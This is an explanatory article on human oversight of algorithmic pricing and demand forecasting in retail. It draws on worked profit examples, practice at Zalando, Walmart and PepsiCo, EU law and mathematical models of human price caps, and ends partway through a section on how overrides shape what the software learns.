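# Human oversight of AI pricing and demand forecasting in retail

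## From demand forecast to shelf price, and where people can intervene

Algorithmic pricing uses software to recommend or set prices from data such as past sales, stock levels and competitors' prices. In retail it usually starts from a demand forecast, a prediction of how many units of a product will sell in a given period, often at each of several possible prices. Software makes these forecasts for a whole catalogue at once. *High-Frequency Pricing at Scale for E-Commerce* (Birr, Huelden and colleagues, 2026) reports that Zalando, a European online fashion retailer, sets prices for around 600,000 products at any given time.

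Most retailers that use these systems let people limit, change or stop the software's decisions. Managers often use the term "human in the loop" to mean that a person can change or stop a decision before or after it takes effect. How much that person can achieve depends on where in the process they intervene and what information they can see at that point.

### Algorithmic, dynamic and personalised pricing

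Public debate about retail pricing tends to treat several different practices as one. Algorithmic pricing means that software does some or all of the calculation. Dynamic pricing means changing a product's price over time as market conditions change. A fishmonger who marks down the last of the cod by hand at five o'clock is pricing dynamically without an algorithm, while a retailer that uses a program to choose one price for a whole season is pricing algorithmically but not dynamically. Usage varies, and Spann, Bertini and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing*, count price changes as dynamic only when software makes them, which would exclude the fishmonger.

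Personalised pricing means showing different people different prices or discounts because of data about them. Critics call it surveillance pricing. The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, describes it as using personal data to set prices by what a company believes an individual will pay. *Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026) distinguishes this from pricing that responds to changes in supply and demand affecting everyone in a market, and acknowledges that the extent of the practice "is not well understood". Under New York law, personalised algorithmic pricing is any dynamic pricing that an algorithm sets using personal data, whatever the seller's purpose (New York State Senate, *Section 349-A Pricing*, 2025).

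A supermarket that follows a program's recommendation to lower the price of strawberries for every shopper on Tuesday is using algorithmic and dynamic pricing, but not personalised pricing. ABC News' *Consumer apprehension grows as US retailers adopt AI-assisted pricing tools* (2026) quotes Walmart's chief executive, John Furner, describing the company's approach in similar terms: "We price the product, not the person."

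### How a forecast becomes a price

In the common design, called "forecast, then optimise", one program predicts demand at a range of prices and a second picks the price that best serves the retailer's goal.

The process starts with data on past sales and prices, stock, the calendar and sometimes page views, much of which needs correcting. *PepsiCo Deploys AI-Driven Pricing and Promotion Optimization at Scale* (Llenas, Salazar-Treviño and colleagues, 2026) describes retail records with missing weeks and with prices that didn't match those in the store because someone had updated the system late. PepsiCo is a manufacturer and plans its prices and promotions through retailers, but the pipeline is the same. Its data scientists added automatic checks that flag implausible combinations of price and volume. Sales also understate demand when a product runs out, because the shop has no record of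 the customers who wanted it afterwards. *Deep Learning based Forecasting* (Kunz, Birr and colleagues, 2023) explains that Zalando estimates the missing demand for a sold-out size from how an article's sales normally divide among its sizes.

The next step is the forecast, which has to cover prices the retailer may never charge. Zalando's weekly system, for instance, predicts sales at 15 discount levels, from zero to 70 per cent, for each of the next 26 weeks. Each prediction should estimate how many units would sell if the retailer changed only the price. Past data are a poor guide to this causal effect because retailers tend to discount whatever is selling slowly. Low prices and weak sales therefore appear together in the records, and a naive model could predict that discounts reduce demand. Kunz and colleagues address this by building in a rule that predicted demand can only rise as the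 discount deepens.

A small example shows the rest. Suppose a product costs the retailer $6 a unit, and the forecast for the coming week at price *p* is 200 − 10*p* units. Each extra dollar on the price loses ten sales. The margin is price minus unit cost, *p* − 6, and profit is the margin times the number sold:

profit = (*p* − 6)(200 − 10*p*)

| Price | Forecast units | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
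| $10 | 100 | $1,000 | $400 |
| $12 | 80 | $960 | $480 |
| $13 | 70 | $910 | $490 |
| $14 | 60 | $840 | $480 |
| $16 | 40 | $640 | $400 |

The best price is $13, which sells 70 units for a profit of $490. Calculus gives the same answer. Profit multiplies out to −10*p*² + 260*p* − 1,200, and its slope, 260 − 20*p*, is zero at 13. Profit changes little near this price, so charging $12 or $14 would reduce it by only $10.

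The margin at $13 is $7, or 54 per cent of the price. Price elasticity is the percentage change in units sold for a one per cent change in price. Here a one per cent rise is 13 cents, which loses 1.3 of the 70 sales, or about 1.86 per cent, so the elasticity is about −1.86. At the most profitable price, the margin as a share of the price equals one divided by the size of the elasticity, which here is 1/1.86, or 54 per cent. Software that underestimates how strongly customers react to price will therefore recommend too high a price, even if its arithmetic is correct.

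Somebody also has to choose what the system should maximise. Liu and Sustik at Walmart Labs chose revenue in *Elasticity Based Demand Forecasting and Price Optimization for Online Retail* (2021), as did the fashion retailer in *Price Optimization in Fashion E-commerce* (2020). On the figures above, maximising revenue sets the price at $10 and earns $90 less profit than maximising profit would. Neither choice is an error, since a retailer may want the extra customers or the warehouse space.

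Publication is the step that customers see. Retailers can change website prices at once, but paper labels used to slow price changes in shops. The gift shops in a case study by Spann and colleagues changed prices only twice a year before they installed electronic shelf labels, small screens that a central system can update. These labels make hourly changes possible, but ABC News reported that Asa Farquhar of Relex Solutions, a retail technology company, said stores typically update them on a regular schedule, often weekly, and that changes during the day are "exceedingly rare" in grocery and general merchandise.

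The week's sales then go back into the data, and the cycle starts again. If the price stays at $13, the retailer collects plenty of evidence about demand at that price and almost none about demand at $10 or $16.

### One forecast, two decisions

Retailers commonly use the same forecast to decide how much stock to buy. *One Global Model, Many Behaviors* (2026), a report on a winning entry in a forecasting competition, describes the usual routine in inventory planning as predicting demand and then ordering based on the prediction. Grocers forecast mainly to restock, as Kunz and colleagues note, while a fashion retailer buys much of its range before the season and cannot reorder, so price is the main thing it can still adjust.

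When a retailer uses the same forecast to set prices and stock levels, an error in the forecast can affect both. *Offline Dynamic Inventory and Pricing Strategy* (2025) gives the example of a grocer that discounts rotisserie chicken on a warm weekend and sells out well before evening. The sales figures then understate demand on the days when it is highest.

Pricing for the $13 product can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a delivery arrives late and only 50 units reach the shelf, though 70 customers want one. Software that treats sales as demand, and doesn't change its estimate of price sensitivity, will now forecast demand of 180 − 10*p*, which matches the 50 sales at $13. Under that forecast the best price is $12, so the retailer cuts the price and orders the 60 units it expects to sell. True demand at $12 is 80, so the shop sells out, turns 20 people away and earns $360 instead of $490.

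Most of that loss comes from the stock order. With enough stock, the wrong price would still have earned $480. Worse, the mistake doesn't show in the sales record, because the forecast was 60 and the shop sold 60. Both weeks' results, 50 units at $13 and 60 at $12, lie on the false line, so a manager who judged the system by its forecast accuracy would find no fault with it. Only the stock record, which shows that the shelf emptied in both weeks, indicates a problem.

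### Five points at which a person can act

People can set guardrails before the system runs, adjust its inputs, approve prices before publication, override them afterwards, or halt the system altogether.

A guardrail is a fixed limit that the system may not cross, such as a price cap, a price floor or a maximum weekly change. The managers of the gift shops wanted a human in the loop, and they mostly added guardrails: highest and lowest prices, restrictions on overnight changes, limits on the gap between comparable products, and rules on how often a price could move in a week. Guardrails work on every product at every hour without anyone watching, and they stop extreme results, including the price that a false spike in demand would produce. They don't catch plausible errors, such as a price of $12 for a product that ought to cost $13, because no sensible cap or floor would exclude it.

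Limits that link the prices of related products can catch some of those less obvious errors. *Lines and Ladders* (Chunduri, B and colleagues, 2026) describes a Walmart system that sorts equivalent products, such as the same item in several colours, into groups that must share one price. Before that, an error of a tenth of an inch in a mirror's recorded dimensions had caused a price gap of $7.50. Either price might have looked reasonable by itself. However, the grouping depends on the same catalogue data, so a bad enough entry can put a product in the wrong group.

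The next intervention is input adjustment, in which a person changes the forecast and the system computes the decision from the new figure. In the week after the late delivery, a buyer who knew about the empty shelf could restore the forecast to 200 − 10*p*, which would return the price to $13 and the order to 70 units. Of the five interventions, only this one corrects price and stock together at the source, but a buyer's bad hunch would also affect both. Input adjustment cannot fix later faults, such as a shelf label that fails to update.

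A reviewer who approves prices before they are published will spot a misplaced decimal point that turns $13 into $1.30. But at ten seconds a price, one reviewer would need more than 1,600 hours to check 600,000 products once. In practice, people can review only the prices that a rule flags, and any error the rule misses is published without review. Tiredness and habit also lead reviewers to accept automated output without enough checking, which is known as automation bias.

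Better screens give reviewers limited help in catching a bad forecast. PepsiCo's planners can edit a single price and immediately see the predicted effect on volume, revenue and margin, which Llenas and colleagues credit with building trust in the tool. But the prediction comes from the same model as the recommendation. If a similar screen used the false forecast, it would show a profit of $360 at $12 and $350 at $13, so a reviewer who correctly suspected that $13 was the better price would see evidence against it.

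An override replaces the system's final price or stock decision with a person's own. An override made after publication can draw on evidence that no reviewer had beforehand, such as complaints, a competitor's response, or a shelf that empties by noon, but sales already made at the wrong price usually stand. Overriding the price also doesn't change the forecast or the stock order. Putting the product back to $13 with 60 units in the shop raises profit from $360 to $420, still $70 short. The best override would be $14, at which demand falls to the 60 units available and profit reaches $480, but a manager would need to know the true demand curve to pick it. Unless someone also corrects the data, the system will recommend $12 again on its next run.

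Halting the software is best suited to failures that spread faster than anyone can correct them one by one, such as a corrupted data feed that misprices a whole department. Staff can do it without a diagnosis, as soon as they suspect that something is badly wrong. But halting doesn't identify which prices are wrong, and the retailer still needs replacements. It might use last week's prices, but these become outdated as costs and demand change. If ordering runs on a separate system, that system may keep buying stock based on the bad forecast after the pricing has stopped. A slow error like the $12 price would never prompt anyone to halt the software.

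### What each kind of evidence can establish

This kind of reasoning shows what could happen in a hypothetical shop. Mathematical models extend it by showing when a limit or an override must help, given certain assumptions about demand and what the person knows. They don't show how often real shops meet those assumptions.

Companies' own accounts are the best sources on how actual systems work, because their writers know the systems firsthand, though they also have reasons to present them well. Llenas and colleagues, all PepsiCo employees, report that in most markets the business accepted about 85 per cent of the promotions their system recommended. They withhold the financial results as commercially sensitive and offer an industry benchmark instead. The acceptance rate is evidence that the business trusted the system, but not that the prices were good.

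Field experiments can show cause and effect because they randomly assign products or stores to treatments, but they are usually limited in time and scope. Birr and colleagues ran 23 such tests at Zalando, each lasting four to ten days, which is long enough to compare profits during a sale but too short to learn whether customers leave over a year. The tests also compared a new system with an older mixture of algorithm and manual work, so they cannot isolate what the people contributed. Laboratory experiments can isolate that contribution. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), participants chose whether to use a pricing algorithm and whether to keep control over its decisions, a choice that researchers could hardly vary at will inside a working retailer. But category managers with bonuses at stake may not behave like participants in a laboratory market.

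Case reports prove that a failure is possible and often show how it happened, but they come to light because something went wrong, so they cannot be used to estimate how often failures occur. In consumer audits, investigators collect the prices that shoppers see. An audit can establish that two people saw different prices for the same item at the same moment, but the reason is usually in the retailer's own records, so an outside auditor has to infer it.

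## How retailers arrange human control in practice

At Zalando, software sets prices by default and people change a minority of them. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) describes this division of work, and three of its four authors worked at the company. The paper is good on who may change a price but less informative about how carefully people look before changing one.

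### Who can change a price at Zalando

Each week Zalando's optimiser uses forecasts at 15 discount levels to choose a discount for every product in every country, aiming to maximise profit while meeting a revenue target. Guardrails limit how large a discount can be and how much a price can change from one week to the next. Zalando needs them partly because forecasts are least reliable at prices it has rarely charged. *Price optimization at Zalando* (Gouttes, 2024), a talk, gives the example of a rule that limits discounts on the best articles to 10 per cent. Zalando never discounts its best-sellers heavily, so a model that predicts their sales at half price has to extrapolate from products that sold badly.

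Once the software has computed its prices, category managers can propose deeper discounts. Each manages one part of the range, such as men's outdoor sportswear, and may spot a change in fashion before it appears in the sales data. They usually make proposals once a week, for products where they think they can improve on the algorithm. A proposal applies the same discount in every country and can only lower a price, so managers can't use it to correct a discount they think is too deep. Huelden and colleagues note that an override may breach the guardrails, which therefore restrict the software more than the staff.

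Pricing managers then approve or reject the proposals for their country in batches, which can hold thousands of products. They check only whether the overall discount fits the country's business constraints, so they can miss large errors in individual discounts. In a batch of 5,000 products, one discount of 70 per cent that should have been 20 raises the simple average by a hundredth of a percentage point. Five hundred discounts that are 20 points too deep raise it by two points, which a manager might notice. If another 500 are 20 points too shallow, the errors cancel out and the average doesn't change.

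This second check covers the changes that people make. If no category manager proposes one, the software's price takes effect without individual approval, which is almost the reverse of what "human in the loop" suggests to most people.

In the period Huelden and colleagues studied, human-set prices made up about 7 per cent of daily price observations. They accounted for about 15 per cent of revenue but only 7 per cent of profit, so a euro of sales at a human-set price earned less than half as much profit as a euro of sales at an algorithmic one. This gap doesn't show that the managers chose badly, because they often step in when a product is overstocked, and a deep discount cuts the margin whoever sets it. To find out whether the managers' choices or the overstocking explained the gap, the researchers blocked some of the changes at random, in experiments covered with the field evidence.

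### Steering a sale with one number

Sales campaigns take up about 35 per cent of Zalando's year and last 6.2 days on average, which leaves little time for a weekly routine. Pricing teams used to combine slow model runs with manual analysis and rules of thumb to reach a target average discount. Birr and colleagues describe the replacement as a decision-support tool that keeps people in charge for financial accountability. The software computes several complete sets of discounts in minutes instead of hours, and the pricing team picks one.

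The sets differ in a single number, α (alpha), which determines how much weight revenue gets. For each product, the software picks the discount with the highest score:

score = long-term profit + α × revenue during the sale

Long-term profit includes what the leftover stock should earn later. Suppose a 20 per cent discount on a jacket would bring in €2,000 of revenue and €1,000 of long-term profit, while a 40 per cent discount would bring in €2,500 and €900. The deeper discount gains €500 of revenue and gives up €100 of profit, so it scores higher when α is above 0.2. A manager who sets α at 0.3 accepts a loss of up to 30 cents of long-term profit for each extra euro of revenue now.

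Nobody can observe α in the sales figures, so the tool shows managers the revenue, profit and average discount it predicts at each value. An earlier design took a financial target for each of 25 countries as input. Gouttes explains that the optimiser couldn't always meet all the targets together and ran too slowly for managers who had to react fast. She also says that some human involvement will always be necessary, because pricing managers answer for the financial targets, have to coordinate with marketing and logistics, and know about events missing from the data, such as a rival's aggressive campaign.

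The choice of α gives people a lot of control over the company's priorities but very little over individual mistakes, since no value of α will correct a wrong forecast for one pair of boots. Decrouez, Huelden and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring Opportunity Cost with Stock Lifetime Value* that trading teams often pursue short-term revenue while Zalando's leadership wants credible estimates of long-term profit, so it matters who chooses α.

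### Why nobody checks every price

An average Zalando category contains about 39,000 products. At ten seconds each, one person would need about 108 hours, or nearly three working weeks, to check them all for one country, and the check must be repeated every week. If every product were on sale in all 25 countries at different prices, the total would be about 2,700 hours. Ten seconds is long enough to notice an odd-looking price, but hardly long enough to look up the stock or a competitor's offer.

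| What one reviewer checks in the category | Prices | Time at ten seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| Every product | 39,000 | 108 h 20 min |
| A 10 per cent sample | 3,900 | 10 h 50 min |
| Human overrides, if they cover 7 per cent of products | 2,730 | 7 h 35 min |
| A random sample of 300 | 300 | 50 min |

Retailers with large catalogues therefore have to choose which prices people check. In review by exception, staff check only flagged prices, such as those that have moved by more than a set amount. A reviewer can check 2,880 prices in an eight-hour day, about 7 per cent of the category, so the rule mustn't flag more than that. Its threshold therefore depends on staffing as well as risk. Birr and colleagues show that Zalando changes prices more often and uses a wider range of discounts during sales. A fixed threshold would then flag more prices just when the team is busiest.

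Review by exception also depends on software detecting unusual situations. *12 Myths About Automated Decision-Making Systems per the EDPS* (2025) is the law firm Fox Rothschild's summary of guidance from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions. According to the summary, most automated systems can't judge their own limits, so they don't reliably hand over to people in such situations. A demand shock that the model mistakes for ordinary growth might produce a moderate price change that no rule flags.

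Random sampling picks prices whether or not they look suspicious, so it can catch errors that a check of suspicious prices would miss. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) gives 10 per cent of decision logs as an example of a sampling rate, but much smaller samples can reveal a widespread fault. If 1 per cent of the prices in a category are wrong, the chance that a random sample of 300 misses them all is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. The reviewer still has to recognise the wrong prices. Someone who recognises only half of them would find at least one about 78 per cent of the time, rather than 95 per cent.

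A sample usually misses rare faults. If five of the 39,000 products have a misplaced decimal point, a 10 per cent sample takes nearly 11 hours to check and will miss all five about 59 per cent of the time. A rule that flags any price below half of last week's would find them immediately. The two methods work better together than alone. A retailer can use rules for errors it can describe in advance and samples for the rest.

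After publication, software compares sales, stock or margins with what the retailer expected and alerts someone when the gap is too large. What the alert measures matters more than how quickly it arrives. In the earlier example of the late delivery, an alert for empty shelves would have caught the problem, but an alert for forecast error would not have.

Retailers can also limit the damage from a faulty pricing method by releasing it in stages, starting with part of the range. Fewer customers are then affected, and the retailer can compare the results with those for products still priced the old way. Zalando's tests of new pricing policies typically run for one to four weeks, according to Decrouez and colleagues. It began testing the sales-campaign system in Italy and the Netherlands in October 2023, and by October 2024 the tests had covered twelve countries. In each test the old process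 priced half of the articles. Before adopting the new system, Zalando required it to "do no harm", which meant performing at least as well as the old process on measures such as revenue and profit.

In a two-week test in summer 2024, Zalando deepened discounts by 20 percentage points on part of a group of 9,705 slow-selling articles. Sales and revenue rose, so a team that looked only at revenue would have called the test a success. But profit fell, as did the company's estimate of what the stock would earn over its remaining life, and Zalando didn't adopt the policy. When Decrouez and colleagues checked the actual results 18 months later, they again estimated a loss, although it was statistically clear only after they limited the influence of extreme values.

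Staged release works best for catching policies that are wrong on average. It can miss a fault in a handful of products because the fault barely changes the average, and a two-week test in a calm period can't show how a system would respond to a shock.

### What other retailers and their suppliers say

Walmart's *How the Shelf Got Smarter and Our Jobs Got Easier* (2026), a company post about its electronic shelf labels, describes price updates as "still people led". Store staff review approved changes and send them to the labels, usually outside shopping hours. A store stocks more than 120,000 items and makes thousands of price updates a week, and Walmart reports that work that took several people days now takes minutes. Reviewing 2,000 updates at ten seconds each would take more than five and a half hours, so staff who finish in minutes can't be judging each price. They are more likely confirming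 that an approved list goes out correctly. The important decisions are made earlier, when the changes are approved, and Walmart doesn't explain in the post who approves them or on what grounds.

Walmart has been more specific about what it won't do. ABC News' *Walmart denies using personal info to set prices* (2026) reports that Furner, the chief executive, pledged that Walmart will not charge more because of who the customer is, the time of day or "a sudden rush for an item". Walmart's web page *Pricing* also rules out surveillance pricing and surge pricing, which it describes as raising prices when customers are most likely to shop.

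These promises amount to public guardrails, but they restrict the reasons for a price rise rather than its size. Software can automatically enforce a 5 per cent cap, but a ban on raising prices because of a rush is harder to enforce, particularly if the software uses a demand forecast to set prices. The ban is also hard for outsiders to check. Furner said that Walmart sometimes raises prices because an item costs more to buy or transport, so a shopper who sees the price of fans go up by $3 in a heatwave can't tell whether the reason was demand or higher costs.

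According to the vendor Relex, retailers with electronic labels typically update prices weekly. This schedule gives staff a fixed period to review prices before they appear. ABC News reports that Relex attributes the schedule to shoppers valuing consistency. The same article mentions researchers who tracked an unnamed grocery chain and found "virtually no surge pricing" after it installed the labels. But with weekly updates, a wrong price may stay on the shelf for days unless someone overrides it.

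The consultancy BCG recommends that a central team run the software and that merchants, the staff responsible for the product range, give "final review and approval before execution". It doesn't explain how merchants could do this for a large catalogue without the kind of batching that Zalando uses. BCG, which sells advice on pricing, also claims that retailers which have moved to AI-powered pricing increased gross profit by 5 to 10 per cent, but it describes no comparison with similar retailers that kept their old methods.

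It is much less clear how many retailers work in any of these ways. Huelden and colleagues call human intervention in algorithmic pricing widespread, and BCG writes that retailers are now adopting AI-powered tools, but neither gives survey figures. Zalando's 7 per cent describes one company, and a vendor's view of what is typical reflects its own customers. A survey would also need careful wording, because a shop where the manager approves every price and a website where staff change one price in fourteen could both truthfully report that they keep a human in the loop.

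### What European law requires

EU law requires human review of some automated decisions, but ordinary retail pricing mostly falls outside these rules.

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, has applied since May 2018. It covers decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on individuals. *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary by the law firm DLA Piper, explains that a reviewer's involvement must be meaningful. It adds that the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, expects the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the outcome.

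Article 22 doesn't apply to a price that is the same for everybody, because such a price isn't a decision about any particular shopper. Zalando's prices vary by country and over time, but Huelden and colleagues state that the company doesn't personalise them. It is less clear whether Article 22 applies to individual prices. 7wData's *GDPR and AI*, a blog post and not a legal authority, lists a price quoted to one person but not to others among the effects that may be significant enough, alongside a refused loan or tenancy. A difference of a few cents on a yoghurt is not that significant, though a very high price for something essential might be. If Article 22 did apply, a manager who saw only the average discount of a batch would probably not count as a meaningful reviewer, because they wouldn't have looked at the decision about the individual. Laws aimed specifically at personalised pricing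 raise separate questions.

The EU's AI Act sets more detailed rules for oversight, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, notice anomalies, override their outputs and stop them. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

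According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the Act's list of high-risk uses in Annex III is exhaustive, and the only pricing it includes is for life and health insurance. The list therefore doesn't cover software that prices retail goods. Such software also falls outside the separate high-risk category for AI built into regulated products. A retailer may still be running a high-risk system if it uses AI to assess customers' creditworthiness for loans. Whether a person reviews a system's output doesn't affect its classification.

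The guidelines are drafts and could still change. The Commission published them on 19 May 2026 and invited comments until 23 June, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026). The duties don't apply yet. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, they start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

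The EDPS wrote its checklist as a self-assessment for EU institutions, not a test of legal compliance. Retailers have no duty to follow it, but much of it would suit a pricing team. It recommends setting a maximum workload for each shift, giving staff authority to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal, and recording and analysing every override. The EDPS warns that a system which needs frequent human intervention to work properly has a design fault, which the organisation should fix before putting the system into use.

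A record of overrides can't establish whether reviewers catch errors. DLA Piper points out that an override rate close to zero may mean the system is excellent or that people rely on it too much. A rate like Zalando's 7 per cent is equally hard to interpret. Suppose 50 of 1,000 prices are wrong and a reviewer changes 70. The override rate is 7 per cent whether the reviewer corrected 45 errors and altered 25 sound prices, or corrected five errors and altered 65 sound prices.

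As a more direct measure, the EDPS suggests planting errors and recording how accurately and quickly people respond. If a retailer put 40 false prices into a test run, the first reviewer would probably stop about 36 and the second about four. Zalando's researchers, Walmart and BCG do not report any such test.

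## Mathematical models of when a human limit or override helps

Chen, Hu and Li (2022), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge*, work out when a simple guardrail, a price cap set by a human, should raise profit even without planted errors. In their example, a petrol station's software recommends $5.10 a gallon while the station around the corner charges $4.80. The manager trusts the software up to a point, but refuses to charge more than $5.00.

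### The cap formula

Under a cap, the retailer charges whichever price is lower:

final price = min{algorithm's price, human cap}

Chen and colleagues define a price's loss as the profit it gives up compared with the best possible price. They assume that the loss never shrinks as the price moves further from the best one in either direction. For the earlier product, with a unit cost of $6 and demand of 200 − 10*p*, the best price is $13 and the loss at price *p* is 10(*p* − 13)².

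A cap has no effect when the algorithm's price is below it. When the algorithm's price is above the cap, the retailer's gain is the loss at the algorithm's price minus the loss at the cap. If the algorithm recommends $16, which loses $90, a cap of $14 cuts the loss to $10, but a cap of $9 raises the loss to $160. The value of the cap is the average of these gains and losses over all the prices the algorithm might recommend, counting zero when the cap has no effect.

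A cap at or above the best price can therefore never hurt, although a very high one rarely has any effect. The most valuable fixed cap is exactly the best price. This is little use as advice, because managers rely on the software to find that price.

### Why a fixed cap usually stops helping

Software that learns well makes smaller errors as it collects data, while the accuracy of a cap based on a manager's experience stays roughly the same. Suppose the software's prices for the $13 product follow a bell curve centered on $13, and one manager sets the cap 50 cents too high while another sets it 50 cents too low.

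| Typical error (standard deviation) in the software's price | Average loss, no cap | Average loss, $13.50 cap | Average loss, $12.50 cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $40.00 | $21.08 | $21.42 |
| $1.00 | $10.00 | $5.93 | $6.57 |
| $0.50 | $2.50 | $1.90 | $3.10 |
| $0.10 | $0.10 | $0.10 | $2.50 |

When the software is poor, both caps nearly halve the loss, even the one that is too low. Once the software's typical error falls to 50 cents, the low cap does more harm than good. The high cap remains harmless but eventually has nothing to correct.

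In ordinary linear regression, the software's average squared error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of observations. Chen and colleagues show that a human limit keeps helping as data accumulates only if the loss from badly placed limits falls at least as fast as this error, or if the limits almost always leave room for the best decision. They call these conditions "impractically high bars" for human knowledge.

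The argument assumes that the software converges on the right price. Chen and colleagues give three cases in which it converges on a wrong answer, so more data don't remove the error and a rough human rule can still help.

### Ignored competitors

Suppose two shops sell the same product, and each shop's weekly demand is 192 − 10*p* + 4*r*, where *p* is its own price and *r* is its rival's. The shops have always changed their prices together, perhaps because they share a supplier. Since *p* and *r* were equal every week, the sales records fit the line 192 − 6*p*. Software without data on the rival's prices therefore estimates that a one-dollar rise loses six sales, but it loses ten if the rival's price doesn't change.

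The model leaves out unit costs and maximises revenue, so with these figures the software recommends $16. Two shops would also choose this price to maximise their joint revenue. But if the rival charges $12, the shop's best reply is also $12.

The human rule is to match the rival's price whenever it is lower. At $12 the shop sells 120 units instead of 80, and revenue rises from $1,280 to $1,440. Chen and colleagues prove that matching beats the software's price unless the rival's price is well below the equilibrium price, at which neither shop could gain by changing its price alone. Their proof assumes that past prices averaged at least the equilibrium price. In this example the equilibrium price is $12, and matching earns more than the software's price until the rival's price falls below $5.33. A unit cost of $6 would raise that limit to about $10.33, so a retailer with thin margins has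 to be more careful about which rivals it matches.

The size of the software's mistake depends on how closely the two shops' past prices moved together. If those prices were uncorrelated, the software would recommend the best reply to the rival's average price, and there would be much less for matching to correct. A retailer could reduce the correlation by testing prices at times unrelated to the rival's changes.

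*Conjectural Variations in Competitive Dynamic Pricing* (2026) models sellers who refit a straight demand line to each new batch of data and then move part of the way towards the price that line implies. Limiting the size of each price change makes their prices more stable, but it doesn't stop them from eventually reaching a wrong price.

### A wrong demand model

Software may also assume that demand falls in a straight line when it follows a curve. Suppose weekly demand is 14,400 divided by the square of the price, so it drops steeply at low prices and slowly at high ones. With a unit cost of $6, the best price is $12, which sells 100 units for a profit of $600. The retailer tests nine prices from $6 to $30, in steps of $3, for long enough that random variation averages out. The straight line that best fits the results implies a price of about $16, which earns about $562. Further weeks of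 testing won't help, because the error comes from assuming a straight line.

A manager without a model can see that $12 earned the most of the nine tested prices. The guardrail in this case keeps the software's price between the tested prices just below and just above $12, which are $9 and $15. It lowers the software's price from $16 to $15 and raises profit to $576, so the retailer recovers a little over a third of the profit lost to the bad model.

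Chen and colleagues prove that such a band can't reduce profit if profit has a single peak and the best price lies inside the band. The best price will lie inside if there are enough observations at each tested price. With few observations, a lucky week may lead the manager to choose the wrong centre, and testing more prices makes that mistake more likely. Their formula suggests that doubling the number of price steps requires roughly 16 times as many observations at each price to keep a similar guarantee. The rule therefore suits a retailer that has tried a few prices for a long time.

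Testing only a few prices produces a wide band, which may never change the price. In the paper's example, the best price is 4 and the band runs from 4 to 6. The fitted line gives a price of about 5.05, which falls inside the band, so the guardrail does not correct the error.

### Contaminated data

The third case is about demand forecasts rather than prices. Suppose one sales record in five overstates demand by 50 units because someone counted a bulk order twice. The software's forecasts will be about ten units too high on average, no matter how many records it has.

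A cap on the forecast can limit the damage. Chen and colleagues show that it never makes the forecast worse if it is set no more than ten units, the average error, below the highest true demand. If true demand ranges from 40 units in a quiet week to 100 in a busy one, any cap of 90 or more is safe, and a cap of 110 or more has no effect. With greater contamination, a cap can be set less precisely and still be useful. Like a price cap, though, a forecast cap misses plausible errors. With a cap of 95 and true demand of 60, the software still forecasts 70.

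Errors can also come from the inputs to the next forecast, such as a badly designed survey of consumer sentiment, so that even a correctly estimated model gives a wrong forecast. Upper and lower limits on the forecast can then help on average, even if they sometimes cut off a correct one. Suppose bad inputs push the forecast up by at least 20 units a fifth of the time, and down by at least 20 units another fifth. Each limit could then be set ten units inside the true range of demand without increasing the average squared error.

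Chen and colleagues compare the cap with software that has no protection against contaminated data. They acknowledge that statistical tests for outliers and more robust estimation methods exist, but leave them out because these usually need some information about the contamination. A retailer that already screens its data, as PepsiCo does, should benefit less from a cap.

### When to cap a suspicious spike

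A manager who sees a sudden jump in forecast demand has to decide whether to limit the price before knowing if the jump is real. Suppose a spike in the data causes the software to estimate that demand for the $13 product has risen to 300 − 10*p* and to raise the price to $18. If the spike is false, the shop sells 20 units and makes a profit of $240, while a $15 cap would have sold 50 units and made $450. If the spike is real, the shop makes $1,440 at $18 and $1,350 with the cap.

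So the cap gains $210 in one case and costs $90 in the other. If *q* is the chance that the spike is false, the cap pays on average when 210*q* is greater than 90(1 − *q*), which means when *q* is above 30 per cent. The same calculation for other caps gives a simple pattern:

| Cap | Gain if the spike is false | Cost if the spike is real | Cap pays when the chance of a false spike exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
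| $17 | $90 | $10 | 10% |
| $16 | $160 | $40 | 20% |
| $15 | $210 | $90 | 30% |
| $14 | $240 | $160 | 40% |
| $13 | $250 | $250 | 50% |

A slight suspicion that a spike is false justifies a loose cap, but holding the price at $13 is justified only if the manager thinks a false spike is at least as likely as a real one. The $15 cap breaks even when the chance of a false spike is 30 per cent, although the best cap at that chance would be $16.50. The $15 cap is the best choice only when the chance is 60 per cent.

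These figures apply only if the shop has enough stock for everyone. If the software orders the 120 units it forecasts selling at $18, and someone caps the price afterwards, a real spike brings 150 customers to a shop with 120 units. Profit falls to $1,080, so the cap costs $360 instead of $90. Even if unsold stock keeps its full value, the cap raises expected profit only when the chance of a false spike is above about 63 per cent. The ordering system therefore needs to account for the cap before it places the order.

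The calculation makes the manager's task easier, because the manager only has to judge whether the chance that a signal reflects a real shock, rather than contamination, is above or below a threshold. How to make that judgment is a separate problem.

### How overrides change what the software learns

Chen and colleagues evaluate one decision at a time, but in practice today's price also determines what the software can learn for tomorrow. Maxime Cohen, Liting Chen, Sentao Miao and Yining Wang model this effect in a paper summarised in *Human-in-the-loop dynamic pricing* (2026), from Charles River Associates (CRA), the consultancy where Cohen works. According to the summary, overrides change the demand signals the algorithm uses to update its recommendations. Early overrides are valuable because they improve what it learns, while later ones are most valuable when they correct its errors.

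An example shows why timing could matter so much. Suppose the software estimates demand for the $13 product as 104 − 4*p*, but true demand is 200 − 10*p*. It charges $16 and forecasts 40 sales, and both formulas give 40 at that price. The forecast matches sales every week, so the software gets no evidence that charging $13 would earn $90 more.

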